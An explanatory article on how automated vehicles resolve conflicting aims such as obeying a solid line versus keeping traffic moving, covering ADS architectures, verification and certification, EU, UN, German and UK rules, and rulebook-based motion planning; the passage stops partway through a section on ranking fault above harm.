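# How automated vehicles resolve conflicting objectives, and how far their learned components can be verified and certified

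## How an automated vehicle decides, and what it means to assure it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human supervising. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or warns while the human driver remains responsible. Both now depend on neural networks, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Both also have to serve several aims at once, since the vehicle should avoid harm, obey traffic law, keep traffic moving and reach its destination. On an ordinary stretch of road, one way of driving meets all of these aims.

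Stretches where none does are easy to find. Suppose a van has broken down in an automated car's lane on a road with one lane in each direction, separated by a solid line that drivers ordinarily may not cross. The lane is 3.6 metres wide, the van stands partly on the verge and takes up 1.4 metres of the lane, and the car is 1.9 metres wide. The car can wait behind the van and hold up the traffic behind it. It can squeeze past inside its own lane with its wheels against the line, which leaves 30 centimetres between the two vehicles and no room for anyone opening a door. Or it can break a traffic rule by crossing the line by 70 centimetres, which leaves a full metre between the vehicles.

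A human driver looks for oncoming traffic and decides in a second or two. For an automated car, someone has to decide beforehand what the car should do, or at least how it will learn to decide. This raises the questions of which behaviour we want when the aims conflict and how anyone can know that the vehicle will deliver it. The second question depends on the first, because until someone has decided what the car should do at the van, there is nothing to check its behaviour against.

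### From sensors to steering

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides driving by time scale. Operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, happen over milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, happen over seconds. Choosing the destination is strategic and falls outside the driving task. Whether to wait or cross the line is therefore a tactical decision, and the small steering corrections that keep the car clear of the van are operational.

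The traditional design for such a system is a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026). The chain starts with the sensors, and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the American robotaxi company Waymo, explains what each contributes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies three-dimensional shape. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks velocity and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo also gives its cars a detailed map, so a car could have a record that the line is solid before any camera detects it.

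Perception turns these signals into a description of the scene: a stationary van 40 metres ahead, a solid line on the left, nobody visible in the oncoming lane. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, do nearly all of this work because nobody knows how to write down by hand what a van looks like in every light. Mistakes at this stage can lead to the wrong decision. For example, the right action depends on whether the van has broken down or is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, and a pair of flashing lamps may be the only visible clue.

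Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. The van will probably stay where it is, but its driver may step out, and a car may come round the bend. Prediction is usually learned as well.

Planning then selects a trajectory, a path with a speed at each point. Many planners generate candidate trajectories and score them with formulas that engineers wrote; in newer ones, a network proposes the trajectory directly. For example, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a research model, takes in camera images and the car's own recent motion and produces 64 waypoints, each with a position and a heading. The waypoints are a tenth of a second apart and cover a little over six seconds of driving. In road tests, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds.

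The people who labelled NVIDIA's training data chose from a fixed list of driving decisions, which includes all the options at the van. The car may stop, yield, make an "in-lane nudge" (a temporary offset without crossing a line) or make an "out-of-lane nudge" (a brief, intentional crossing to gain clearance around a blockage). The type of line, solid or dashed, is on a separate list of factors, and labellers recorded a factor only if it influenced the decision. The scheme thus treats crossing a line as an ordinary manoeuvre, and the line's legal meaning as one consideration among many.

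Control, the last step, converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. It is the most conventional step and often has no learned components.

### One network or several

Each hand-over between modules can lose something. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. The planner also works from a summary that leaves out much of what the sensors recorded. If the summary has no field for "man in overalls walking towards the van with a tow rope", the planner will not receive that information.

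The response is end-to-end driving, in which one network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls. In the simplest kind of training, the network proposes an action, and the training software compares it with what a human driver did and passes the error back through the network, adjusting each layer slightly. The early systems mapped camera images directly to steering angles and had a well-known weakness, which the survey traces through the literature. A network that copies good drivers sees few examples of recovering from a mistake, so its errors can compound once it drifts off course.

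Tesla is the most prominent advocate of the approach. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described a single network in which training signals run from the controls back to the sensors, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. One of his examples, whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane, closely resembles the blocked lane. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network trained on human driving learns human values. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he says Tesla gave up its older modular code, which was easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult".

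He is surely right about the difficulty. But a network trained on human driving learns what drivers do, including crossing solid lines when they shouldn't, rather than what people would endorse on reflection. It also contains no ranking of aims that an engineer or a regulator could read.

Waymo draws the opposite lesson. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, handles rare scenes that need interpretation, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is technically clear. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories. Waymo trains all three parts end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and road features as intermediate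 outputs, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

In its 2026 account, Waymo describes that layer as a non-negotiable, hard backstop that tests plans against physical constraints and traffic laws. It also describes the layer as "AI-based". If any part of the layer is learned, that part also needs evidence that it works.

Waymo has a commercial stake in this argument. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with 15 years of testing behind it, and that this experience makes Waymo's case more credible but does not settle the debate.

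The two camps are also closer than their publicity suggests. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, notes that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. Wayve, a British developer, presents its system as a single model, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Guan and colleagues define the term just as broadly. They say most current end-to-end systems keep some internal structure, and are end-to-end because training shapes that structure around the final driving plan.

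Assurance depends on whether the system exposes anything between sensors and trajectory that a person can test. If a car that represents objects explicitly crosses the line into a cyclist's path, its engineers can check whether it detected the cyclist. They can also test the detection stage alone on scenes whose contents they already know. With a single opaque network, they have little more than the trajectory to examine. NVIDIA is trying another approach, in which the model writes a reason before generating its trajectory. Further training improved the agreement between reasons and actions by 37 per cent on NVIDIA's own measure, which also shows that a written reason does not guarantee the action that follows.

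### Who is driving, and where

Responsibility for the choice at the van depends on how much of the driving the system does. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Only the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters much here.

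At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises and stays responsible throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the approval rules for these systems. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission whose vehicle forum writes technical rules for much of the world. The regulation requires systems to be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres they initiate, but when the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system assists without ensuring that it is legal. UNECE acknowledges that full compliance may not be possible because the rules vary so much between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

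From Level 3 upwards, the ADS performs the complete driving task. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, a Level 4 system needs nobody within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such conditions. (Each country's liability law determines who pays or faces charges after a crash.) With no driver to compensate, the system itself must decide whether to cross the solid line. EU law allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill, but the operator may not drive. A driverless shuttle could stop behind the van, propose crossing the line, and wait for someone in a control room to agree.

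The stated conditions are the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is designed to work. A developer can define the ODD to exclude situations that require hard choices. A car that drives itself only on motorways with a central barrier will never have to make the decisions about oncoming lanes that a city robotaxi will eventually face.

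When an ADS cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or fog has taken it outside its ODD, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place. The European Commission defines it as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Waiting behind the broken-down van is an ordinary driving decision, not a minimal risk condition, although the two look alike to a driver behind. Stopping also carries risks, since a car stopped in a live lane becomes an obstacle like the van.

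The wording on this point has been shifting. The first global rules for automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the supplier AUTOCRYPT. A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and The Korea Herald reports that their drafters expect them to take effect in January 2027. During the drafting, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on vehicles that fail to reach this condition, noted that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached it but stopped somewhere unsafe, and did not define an unsafe place to stop.

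### Specification, verification, validation, certification

Engineers use these four words for different parts of assurance, which a speed limiter can illustrate. A specification is a precise statement of what a component must do. For the limiter, it could read, "Whenever the measured speed is at or above the set limit, the command to the motor is zero." The limiter takes in two numbers and outputs one, and the specification covers every case.

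Verification means showing that the component meets its specification. For a few lines of limiter code, an engineer can prove this mathematically, which is called formal verification. Validation means showing that the system, as specified and built, is safe and fit for its use in the world. A verified limiter can still fail validation because the speedometer reads low, the car gathers speed downhill with the motor command at zero, or the limit comes from an out-of-date map. The proof still holds in these cases because the specification did not cover them.

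A pedestrian detector is hard to specify. The requirement "Report every pedestrian within 60 metres" does not settle whether the detector should report a child behind a parked car with one foot showing, or a life-size figure on a poster. The detector also receives only numbers. A colour image of 448 by 280 pixels, an example size in NVIDIA's paper, consists of 376,320 of them. Nobody can state in terms of those numbers which images contain a pedestrian, which is why developers train a network. Instead of a full specification, they use labelled images and a target success rate. This establishes how well the detector performs on those images, but its performance on the street has to be inferred.

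The same contrast runs through UN Regulation No 171. UNECE defines the current maximum speed as the speed up to which the system will control the vehicle, which a tester can check with a stopwatch. It defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise" an object, but the definition does not specify how reliably or which objects. UNECE acknowledges the general problem and grades its requirements accordingly. It uses "shall" for things the system must do, "shall aim to" where circumstances may prevent the system from succeeding, and "shall be designed to" where performance is hard to test directly and assessors examine the design instead.

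Certification is an authority's or assessor's formal acceptance that a system meets stated requirements. For an ADS in the EU, the manufacturer submits its specifications, acceptance criteria, and verification and validation results, and must conclude that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The manufacturer must also address hazards that arise without a fault, such as a detector missing a pedestrian while every part works as built. The Commission counts these under "operational safety", separately from malfunctions. A certificate therefore records a judgement about evidence. Manufacturers increasingly organise this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

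The choice at the van can be specified less fully than the limiter but more fully than the detector. If the van is stationary, the line is solid and the oncoming lane is empty for 150 metres, an engineer could write down what the car must do, for instance as a rulebook (a set of rules with a priority order), and check a planner against it. But somebody must first decide whether obeying the solid line takes priority over the extra 70 centimetres of clearance, and the car gets its facts from perception, which nobody can fully specify.

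## What the law tells a vehicle to put first

Lawmakers are the obvious people to decide whether obeying a solid line matters more than leaving extra clearance, and those in the EU have partly done so. The European Commission sets performance requirements for fully automated vehicles in Annex II of Regulation 2022/1426. Under point 1.1.2, the automated driving system (ADS) must drive at safe speeds, keep appropriate distances from other road users, and adapt to the surrounding traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow. It must also "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Under point 1.3, it must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates.

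This list ranks only human life explicitly. The ADS must adapt to traffic in a "safety oriented way", so safety presumably comes before traffic flow in general. But Annex II does not rank traffic flow against the traffic rules, which conflict when a car is stuck behind a broken-down van and the oncoming lane is empty.

Point 1.3 also has no exceptions, even for emergencies. By contrast, a provision a few lines later limits acceleration in vehicles with standing passengers to 2.4 metres per second squared where no specific traffic rule applies, but accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding the limit.

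### How much risk to life counts

Nobody can apply "highest priority" literally, because every journey carries some risk to life, and a car that put the smallest reduction in that risk above everything else would never drive. The Commission avoids this by asking whether the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, judged against manual driving in comparable service. Under point 7.1.1, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria and must take into account accident data where they exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

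The law therefore fixes what comes first, and the manufacturer proposes how small a risk must be before the other aims count. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, objected to this in its comments on the draft, arguing that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. The Commission kept the clause. Approval authorities still assess the manufacturer's criteria, as ETSC recognised, but the objection is reasonable because a stricter threshold costs the manufacturer money, which gives it a reason to propose a looser one.

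### When someone is at risk whatever the car does

Points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.1.2 cover emergencies in which every available action endangers somebody. The ADS may not weight people by personal characteristics, so a manufacturer cannot program it to spare a child rather than a pensioner. It also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside, so it cannot be programmed to protect its passengers at a pedestrian's expense.

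The second of these duties applies in only one direction, so it does not stop a manufacturer from ranking pedestrians above passengers. Neither point mentions the number of people at risk, so the text does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to avoid endangering five.

Under point 2.1.2, the strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should also take account of road users' vulnerability. This is compatible with the ban on considering personal characteristics as long as vulnerability depends on how someone is travelling. Any cyclist, for example, is vulnerable because a bicycle has no bodywork to protect its rider. A wheelchair user is a harder case, because the wheelchair is both a means of travel and evidence of a disability.

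These clauses remain in force unchanged, although *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the rules in March 2026. It replaced the definitions of operational and tactical functions, which had relied on milliseconds and seconds. The new definition of a tactical function expressly includes deciding whether to overtake. The regulation also made possible the unlimited production of cars with automated valet parking, which the small-series scheme had previously limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

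The duty is stricter for valet parking. The system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path, and it may not exceed 30 km/h. The Commission can require this because a slow car in a car park can nearly always stop in time, and stopping there causes other people little trouble. On a public road, a car may be unable to stop in time, and stopping may cause other people much more trouble.

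### The UN's distinction between causing and failing to avoid

The UN vehicle forum voted for two related texts in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to bring it into its own law. The other is UN Regulation No 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet binding. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

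Regulation No 185 and the global technical regulation grew out of the same drafting work, and commentators have quoted the behaviour clauses from the January draft of the latter. Later changes appear to have been small. The drafting group accepted only minor amendments between January and May, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The final corrections to No 185 mostly concern numbering, brackets, fallback requirements and data recording (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The January wording is therefore a reasonable guide to the behaviour that No 185 requires, but not a substitute for its text.

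Under the UN draft, an ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause" a collision, and when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity", the law firm Sidley reports in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The duty not to cause a collision is absolute, while the duty to mitigate only requires the ADS to try. Under EU law, what matters is how a manoeuvre affects the risk to human life, whereas under the UN draft it also matters who caused the collision.

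This can affect whether the car should wait at the van or cross the line. If the car crosses and an oncoming motorcyclist swerves into a ditch, the car very likely caused that crash. If the car waits and an inattentive driver runs into it from behind, most people would blame the other driver. A manufacturer worried about the first duty therefore has a reason to make the car wait, even if its data showed that waiting was slightly more dangerous overall.

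The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, told the American regulator that the first duty was unachievable, citing obscured sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. Part of this does not show that the duty is unachievable, since a car that brakes promptly but still hits someone who leaps in front of it has not obviously caused the collision. The point about sensors is harder for the industry to defend, because a car that drives too fast for what its obscured sensors can detect has contributed to any crash that results, and a regulator may reasonably want to forbid driving that way.

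Regulation No 185 also covers unreasonable disruption of traffic (paragraph 6.1.2.3). In April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on what this permits, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. Under the proposal, a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. None of these examples resembles a car that has spent ten minutes behind a broken-down van, so they don't help decide whether that car is disrupting traffic unreasonably.

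The general standard behind the individual duties is that the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance complains that the draft gives no way to measure this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the official guidance. The proposal would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, without presuming any one approach to be better. Two manufacturers could therefore describe different careful drivers, one who waits behind the van and one who goes round it, and each could defend its choice.

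### Germany's ranking and Britain's unfinished one

Germany has gone further than the EU in ranking harms. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each and put human life first. A car should therefore hit a parked vehicle rather than a person. If human lives are at risk either way, the Act, like EU law, forbids weighting them by personal characteristics.

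The Act also has a rule for when a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. This rule receives less attention but matters more in the case of the van. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor and supplies the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre that does not endanger road safety, but the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

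Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is looser. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, and the Act treats it as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Parliament thus accepted that authorised vehicles would sometimes break traffic rules, but it did not specify whether a manufacturer may plan for them to do so.

The Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must prepare with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport opened a call for evidence on the statement in June 2025, when the government aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. The Act itself does not rank harms as German law does.

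### Whether a car should ever break a traffic rule

The EU's point 1.3 and the German rule both treat obeying traffic law as the safe default. But *Ethics of Automated Vehicles: Breaking Traffic Rules for Road Safety*, a report discussed by the IET, the engineering institution, warns that a strict ban on rule-breaking may make roads less safe. Nick Reed, a transport consultant whom the IET quotes, points out that automated vehicles can still create collision risks because of technical limits and the complexity of traffic. He favours "ethical goal functions", which would let developers optimise driving for safety under uncertainty. The IET adds that the European Commission had itself suggested that vehicles might have to break strict traffic rules to minimise risk, provided they did so transparently.

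The argument is most persuasive in an emergency. If a child runs into the road and the car can miss her only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane, hardly anyone would want it to stay in lane, and it would have no time to consult a supervisor. Annex II already supports crossing the line, since it requires evasive steering where appropriate and puts human life first.

The case for crossing the line is weaker at the van because the car can usually wait there in reasonable safety. Crossing mostly saves other people's time. It also leaves more clearance than squeezing past the van, but the car can avoid both by waiting.

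Traffic rules make other people predictable, which is the main argument against breaking them. A motorcyclist approaching a bend relies on the solid line to keep oncoming vehicles out of her lane. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* summarises a submission to the UN drafting group in which China described inconsistent adherence to traffic rules as a safety risk. China proposed that automated vehicles follow the same rules as human drivers, and presented a test method with 398 evaluation criteria across 12 core driving tasks. The method combines simulation, closed-site tests and driving on real roads.

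Enforcement is a second difficulty. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, suggested reporting mechanisms to ensure that automated vehicles respect local traffic law. The EU's recording rules would not provide such mechanisms. They include a flag for the start of an "intentional lane crossing", but the vehicle need only store it if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds, so a car that crossed solid lines every day without such an event need not record any of the crossings.

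Manufacturers may also use goal functions to excuse their own choices. Reed sees it as an advantage that goal functions would allow "differentiation of products according to brand values", but a critic could object that a company might market a brisker car and describe its hurried driving as safe. ETSC raised a related concern about the EU's monitoring rules. After the diesel emissions scandal, it thought the rules relied too heavily on manufacturers' goodwill, and it wanted third parties to have direct access to the raw data.

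American carmakers have a different objection. The Alliance supports compliance with traffic rules as a design objective, but argues that the rules cannot serve as an objective federal standard because they vary by locality and often require judgement. China's 398 criteria suggest that engineers can write down much of traffic law, but judgement is still needed, including when a manufacturer decides whether to leave a rule's exceptions out of its software.

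When a human driver crosses a line on the road, a police officer or a court can excuse that one decision afterwards, whereas a manufacturer decides in advance for every car it sells. A bad exception to a traffic rule is therefore more dangerous, but an authority can examine it before anyone relies on it. Emergencies probably need a general permission, because nobody can list them all. For foreseeable cases such as a blocked lane, lawmakers can write the exception into traffic law, where other road users can learn it too.

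### The blocked lane under these texts

Britain's Highway Code already allows a driver to cross a solid centre line where necessary to pass a stationary vehicle, provided the road is clear. An automated car could do the same without breaking a rule, so obeying the law would not conflict with keeping traffic moving. German traffic rules forbid crossing a solid line even partly, so a car that could not pass within its lane would have to stop, propose the crossing and wait for its supervisor's decision. Point 1.3 of the EU rules incorporates whichever national rule applies, so the same car may have to behave differently on either side of a border. ETSC asked how authorities would check this and wanted road tests in each country.

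The remaining option is to squeeze past inside the lane, leaving 30 centimetres between the vehicles. This may be the most dangerous choice, since the van's driver could open a door, but a crude reading of the rules would favour it because the vehicle doesn't cross the line and traffic keeps moving. The only clause in point 1.1.2 that directly addresses the gap requires "appropriate distances" and gives no figure.

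Even if the manufacturer decides that 30 centimetres is too little, Annex II does not specify how long the car may hold up traffic before the disruption matters, or whether a small reduction in risk to the van's driver falls under "the protection of human life" and so outranks the rule against crossing the line. The planner cannot compare waiting with crossing until both questions are answered. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer answers them, subject to the approval authority's assessment.

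## Ranking rules instead of weighing costs

A planner usually compares waiting with crossing by turning both into numbers. Suppose an engineer sets a penalty of 10 for every second the car spends over the line and 1 for every second of delay. Passing the van puts the car over the line for 1.5 seconds and delays it by 5, so the penalty for crossing is 1.5 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 20. If the van will block the lane for another minute, the penalty for waiting is 60 and the car crosses. If the van will be gone in 15 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 15 and the car waits.

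This is a weighted sum, the most common way to set priorities in motion planning according to *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026). The method is attractive because it yields a single number that ordinary optimisation software can minimise, and both answers above look sensible. However, it is hard to choose the weight, which was 10 in this example.

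### What weights cannot express

The weight here makes one second over the line count as much as ten seconds of delay. That may be too strict on a straight, empty road, and it is reckless just before a blind bend, because avoiding a long enough delay would justify any amount of crossing. The engineer can set higher weights for bends, rain and school hours, but then most of the decision lies in the choice of weight. Halder and colleagues add that people easily misread weights, and that the quantities often need rescaling before it makes sense to add them.

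Human drivers don't seem to use stable weights either. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, used 4,396 encounters from drone recordings of an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk to estimate the weights on safety and progress that would make each driver's choice the best option. The weights mostly clustered near the extremes, as if drivers considered almost only safety or almost only progress. The researchers also fitted a model in which a driver requires a minimum level of safety and, among the options that meet it, considers only progress. The estimated weights differed significantly between speed bands in 72 per cent of comparisons, while the minimum safety levels did so in 42 per cent.

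The minimum level is steadier, but it doesn't clearly describe driving better than weights do. Some set of weights could explain every choice in the data, while the minimum-level model left many unexplained. Weights also predicted drivers' choices better at the intersection and the roundabout, though the minimum level did better at the crosswalk, where drivers are most cautious.

Weighted sums also have a mathematical limitation. A third option at the van is for the car to wait 30 seconds until the van's driver has moved clear, then pass closer to the van and spend only 1 second over the line. The penalty for each second over the line is w.

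| Option | Seconds over the line | Seconds of delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to go | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Cross at once | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5w + 5 |
| Wait, then cross briefly | 1 | 30 | w + 30 |

The third option beats waiting only if w is below 30, and it beats crossing at once only if w is above 50. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the car will never choose the third option, even though it is a reasonable compromise and neither of the other options is better on both objectives.

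Engineers call the set of best compromises the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If we plot these options on a graph, minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards from the origin until it touches one of them. Changing the weights tilts the line, but it never first touches a point in a dent, or non-convex part, of the front.

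### Putting the aims in order

The main alternative is to rank the aims. A lexicographic order compares two options on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. If staying behind the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car waits whether the van will be there for a minute or an hour.

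No cost function can reproduce this order over continuous quantities. Suppose a function h gave every outcome a number that matched the ranking exactly, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. For any given time over the line, an outcome with a minute's delay is worse than one with no delay, so h must give it a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. For a slightly longer time over the line, both outcomes are worse than both of the earlier ones, so their gap lies entirely above the first. Every possible time therefore has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every time could be matched with a different fraction. This is impossible because the fractions can be put in a numbered list and the points on a continuous scale cannot, so h cannot exist.

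Rounding gets around this. If the car rounds time over the line to tenths of a second, and delay never exceeds 600 seconds, then a penalty of 601 per tenth reproduces the ranking exactly. Halder and colleagues' planner relies on this kind of rounding.

A strict order also causes a practical problem. If the top rule rewards every extra centimetre of clearance, a centimetre outweighs an hour of delay and the lower rules almost never matter. The usual remedy is a threshold. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule an acceptable level of risk and treats everything at or below that level as equally good, so lower rules can still affect the choice. EU law has much the same structure, since it puts human life first but judges the risk to life against acceptance criteria.

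Thresholds also allow the compromise that no weight could produce. If staying off the line ranks first, the car waits, and if avoiding delay ranks first, it crosses at once. But if the top rule is "no more than 30 seconds of delay" and the next is "as little time over the line as possible", the car waits 30 seconds and then crosses briefly.

### Rulebooks

A full ranking requires someone to order every pair of rules, including pairs nobody has thought about. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a looser structure in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving developer owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

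A rulebook compares complete outcomes, which include the car's trajectory and the movements of everyone else in the scene. Each rule r gives an outcome x a score r(x), which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to count the time spent above the limit, or to multiply that time by the excess speed. If the rule instead scored 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to stop speeding. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes.

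For the same reason, the formalism does not classify any outcome as infeasible. Many planners treat some requirements as hard constraints and find no solution when no trajectory satisfies them all. A rulebook can always compare the remaining options, however bad they are.

The priorities form a preorder, which means that each rule ranks equal to itself and the ranking is transitive. For example, if collisions matter more than clearance, and clearance more than comfort, then collisions matter more than comfort. One rule can rank strictly above another, as collision avoidance ranks above the correct use of turn signals in an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). Two rules can also have equal rank, or be incomparable, which means that nobody has ranked them against each other.

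The rulebook uses these priorities to rank outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse than y, x scores better on some strictly higher-priority rule. It is strictly better if y is not also at least as good as x. Censi and colleagues prove that this ranking is itself a preorder, so it can never place a above b, b above c and c above a.

### Four ways past an obstacle

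Their example of an obstructed lane resembles the blocked lane behind the van. The car can take one of four trajectories, and four rules score them.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: ends at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
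| d: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, unranked against each other. This ordering decides four of the six pairs of trajectories. Trajectories b, c and d all rank above a because they get past the obstacle, and blockage outranks every rule on which they do worse. Trajectory c ranks above d because it is shorter and otherwise the same.

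The remaining pairs, b against c and b against d, are incomparable. Trajectory c does worse than b on lane keeping, and only a gain on blockage could override that, but the two tie on blockage. Trajectory b does worse than c on clearance, and it has no gain that could override that either. The rulebook eliminates a and d and leaves whoever builds the car to choose between squeezing past (b) and crossing the line (c).

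Adding one priority determines which path the car takes. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, and got these two paths.

The scores in the table are all-or-nothing, but in that experiment the clearance rule measured how far the gap fell short of a required distance. When clearance ranks first, the car crosses the line by 70 centimetres if the required gap at the van is 1 metre, and by 20 centimetres if it is half a metre. The car's path therefore depends on the distance set in the rule as well as the rule's rank.

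Ranking blockage first is a bigger decision, because it ensures that the car will not simply wait. If blockage ranked below clearance and lane keeping, and the car could stop well back from the van without violating either, waiting would beat every way of passing. German law in effect ranks the rules this way, because it makes the car stop rather than break a traffic rule on its own initiative.

### Extending a rulebook without undoing it

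Censi and colleagues expect several parties to write a rulebook in stages. A base version could contain the rules most countries share, and each country and manufacturer could then add to it using three permitted operations.

Priority refinement adds a priority between rules that had none, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance. Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for instance by adding their scores with positive weights. In one experiment, the team merged a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction with a penalty for sharp turning, and the car's path depended on the weight they chose. A rulebook can therefore still use weights, but only among rules of the same rank. Wongpiromsarn notes that a weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank, while a lexicographic order corresponds to one that ranks every rule above or below every other.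 The third operation, augmentation, adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each of these operations preserves every strict preference between outcomes (Theorem 19 of the 2019 paper). If the base rulebook ranks c above d, no permitted addition can make the car prefer d to c, and both refined orders above keep c ahead of d and put a last. The operations do not necessarily preserve ties. A new bottom rule may rank one outcome above another that the base rulebook treats as equivalent, which is harmless and usually the purpose of adding the rule.

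This would let a government fix the important priorities and leave the rest open without having to check every manufacturer's additions for contradictions. But the guarantee does not hold if someone inserts a rule higher up. The paper's appendix shows that a new rule at the top or in the middle can reverse an existing preference, and that even a new rule with no stated relation to an old one can make two options incomparable where one was clearly preferred before. Legislators tend to discover missing rules after something has gone wrong, and those rules are unlikely to belong at the bottom.

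### Ranking fault above harm

The most contentious example in the paper concerns blame. A car is travelling too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane. If the opposite lane is empty, the rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing a double line, so the car swerves. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car will hit something whatever it does. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane.

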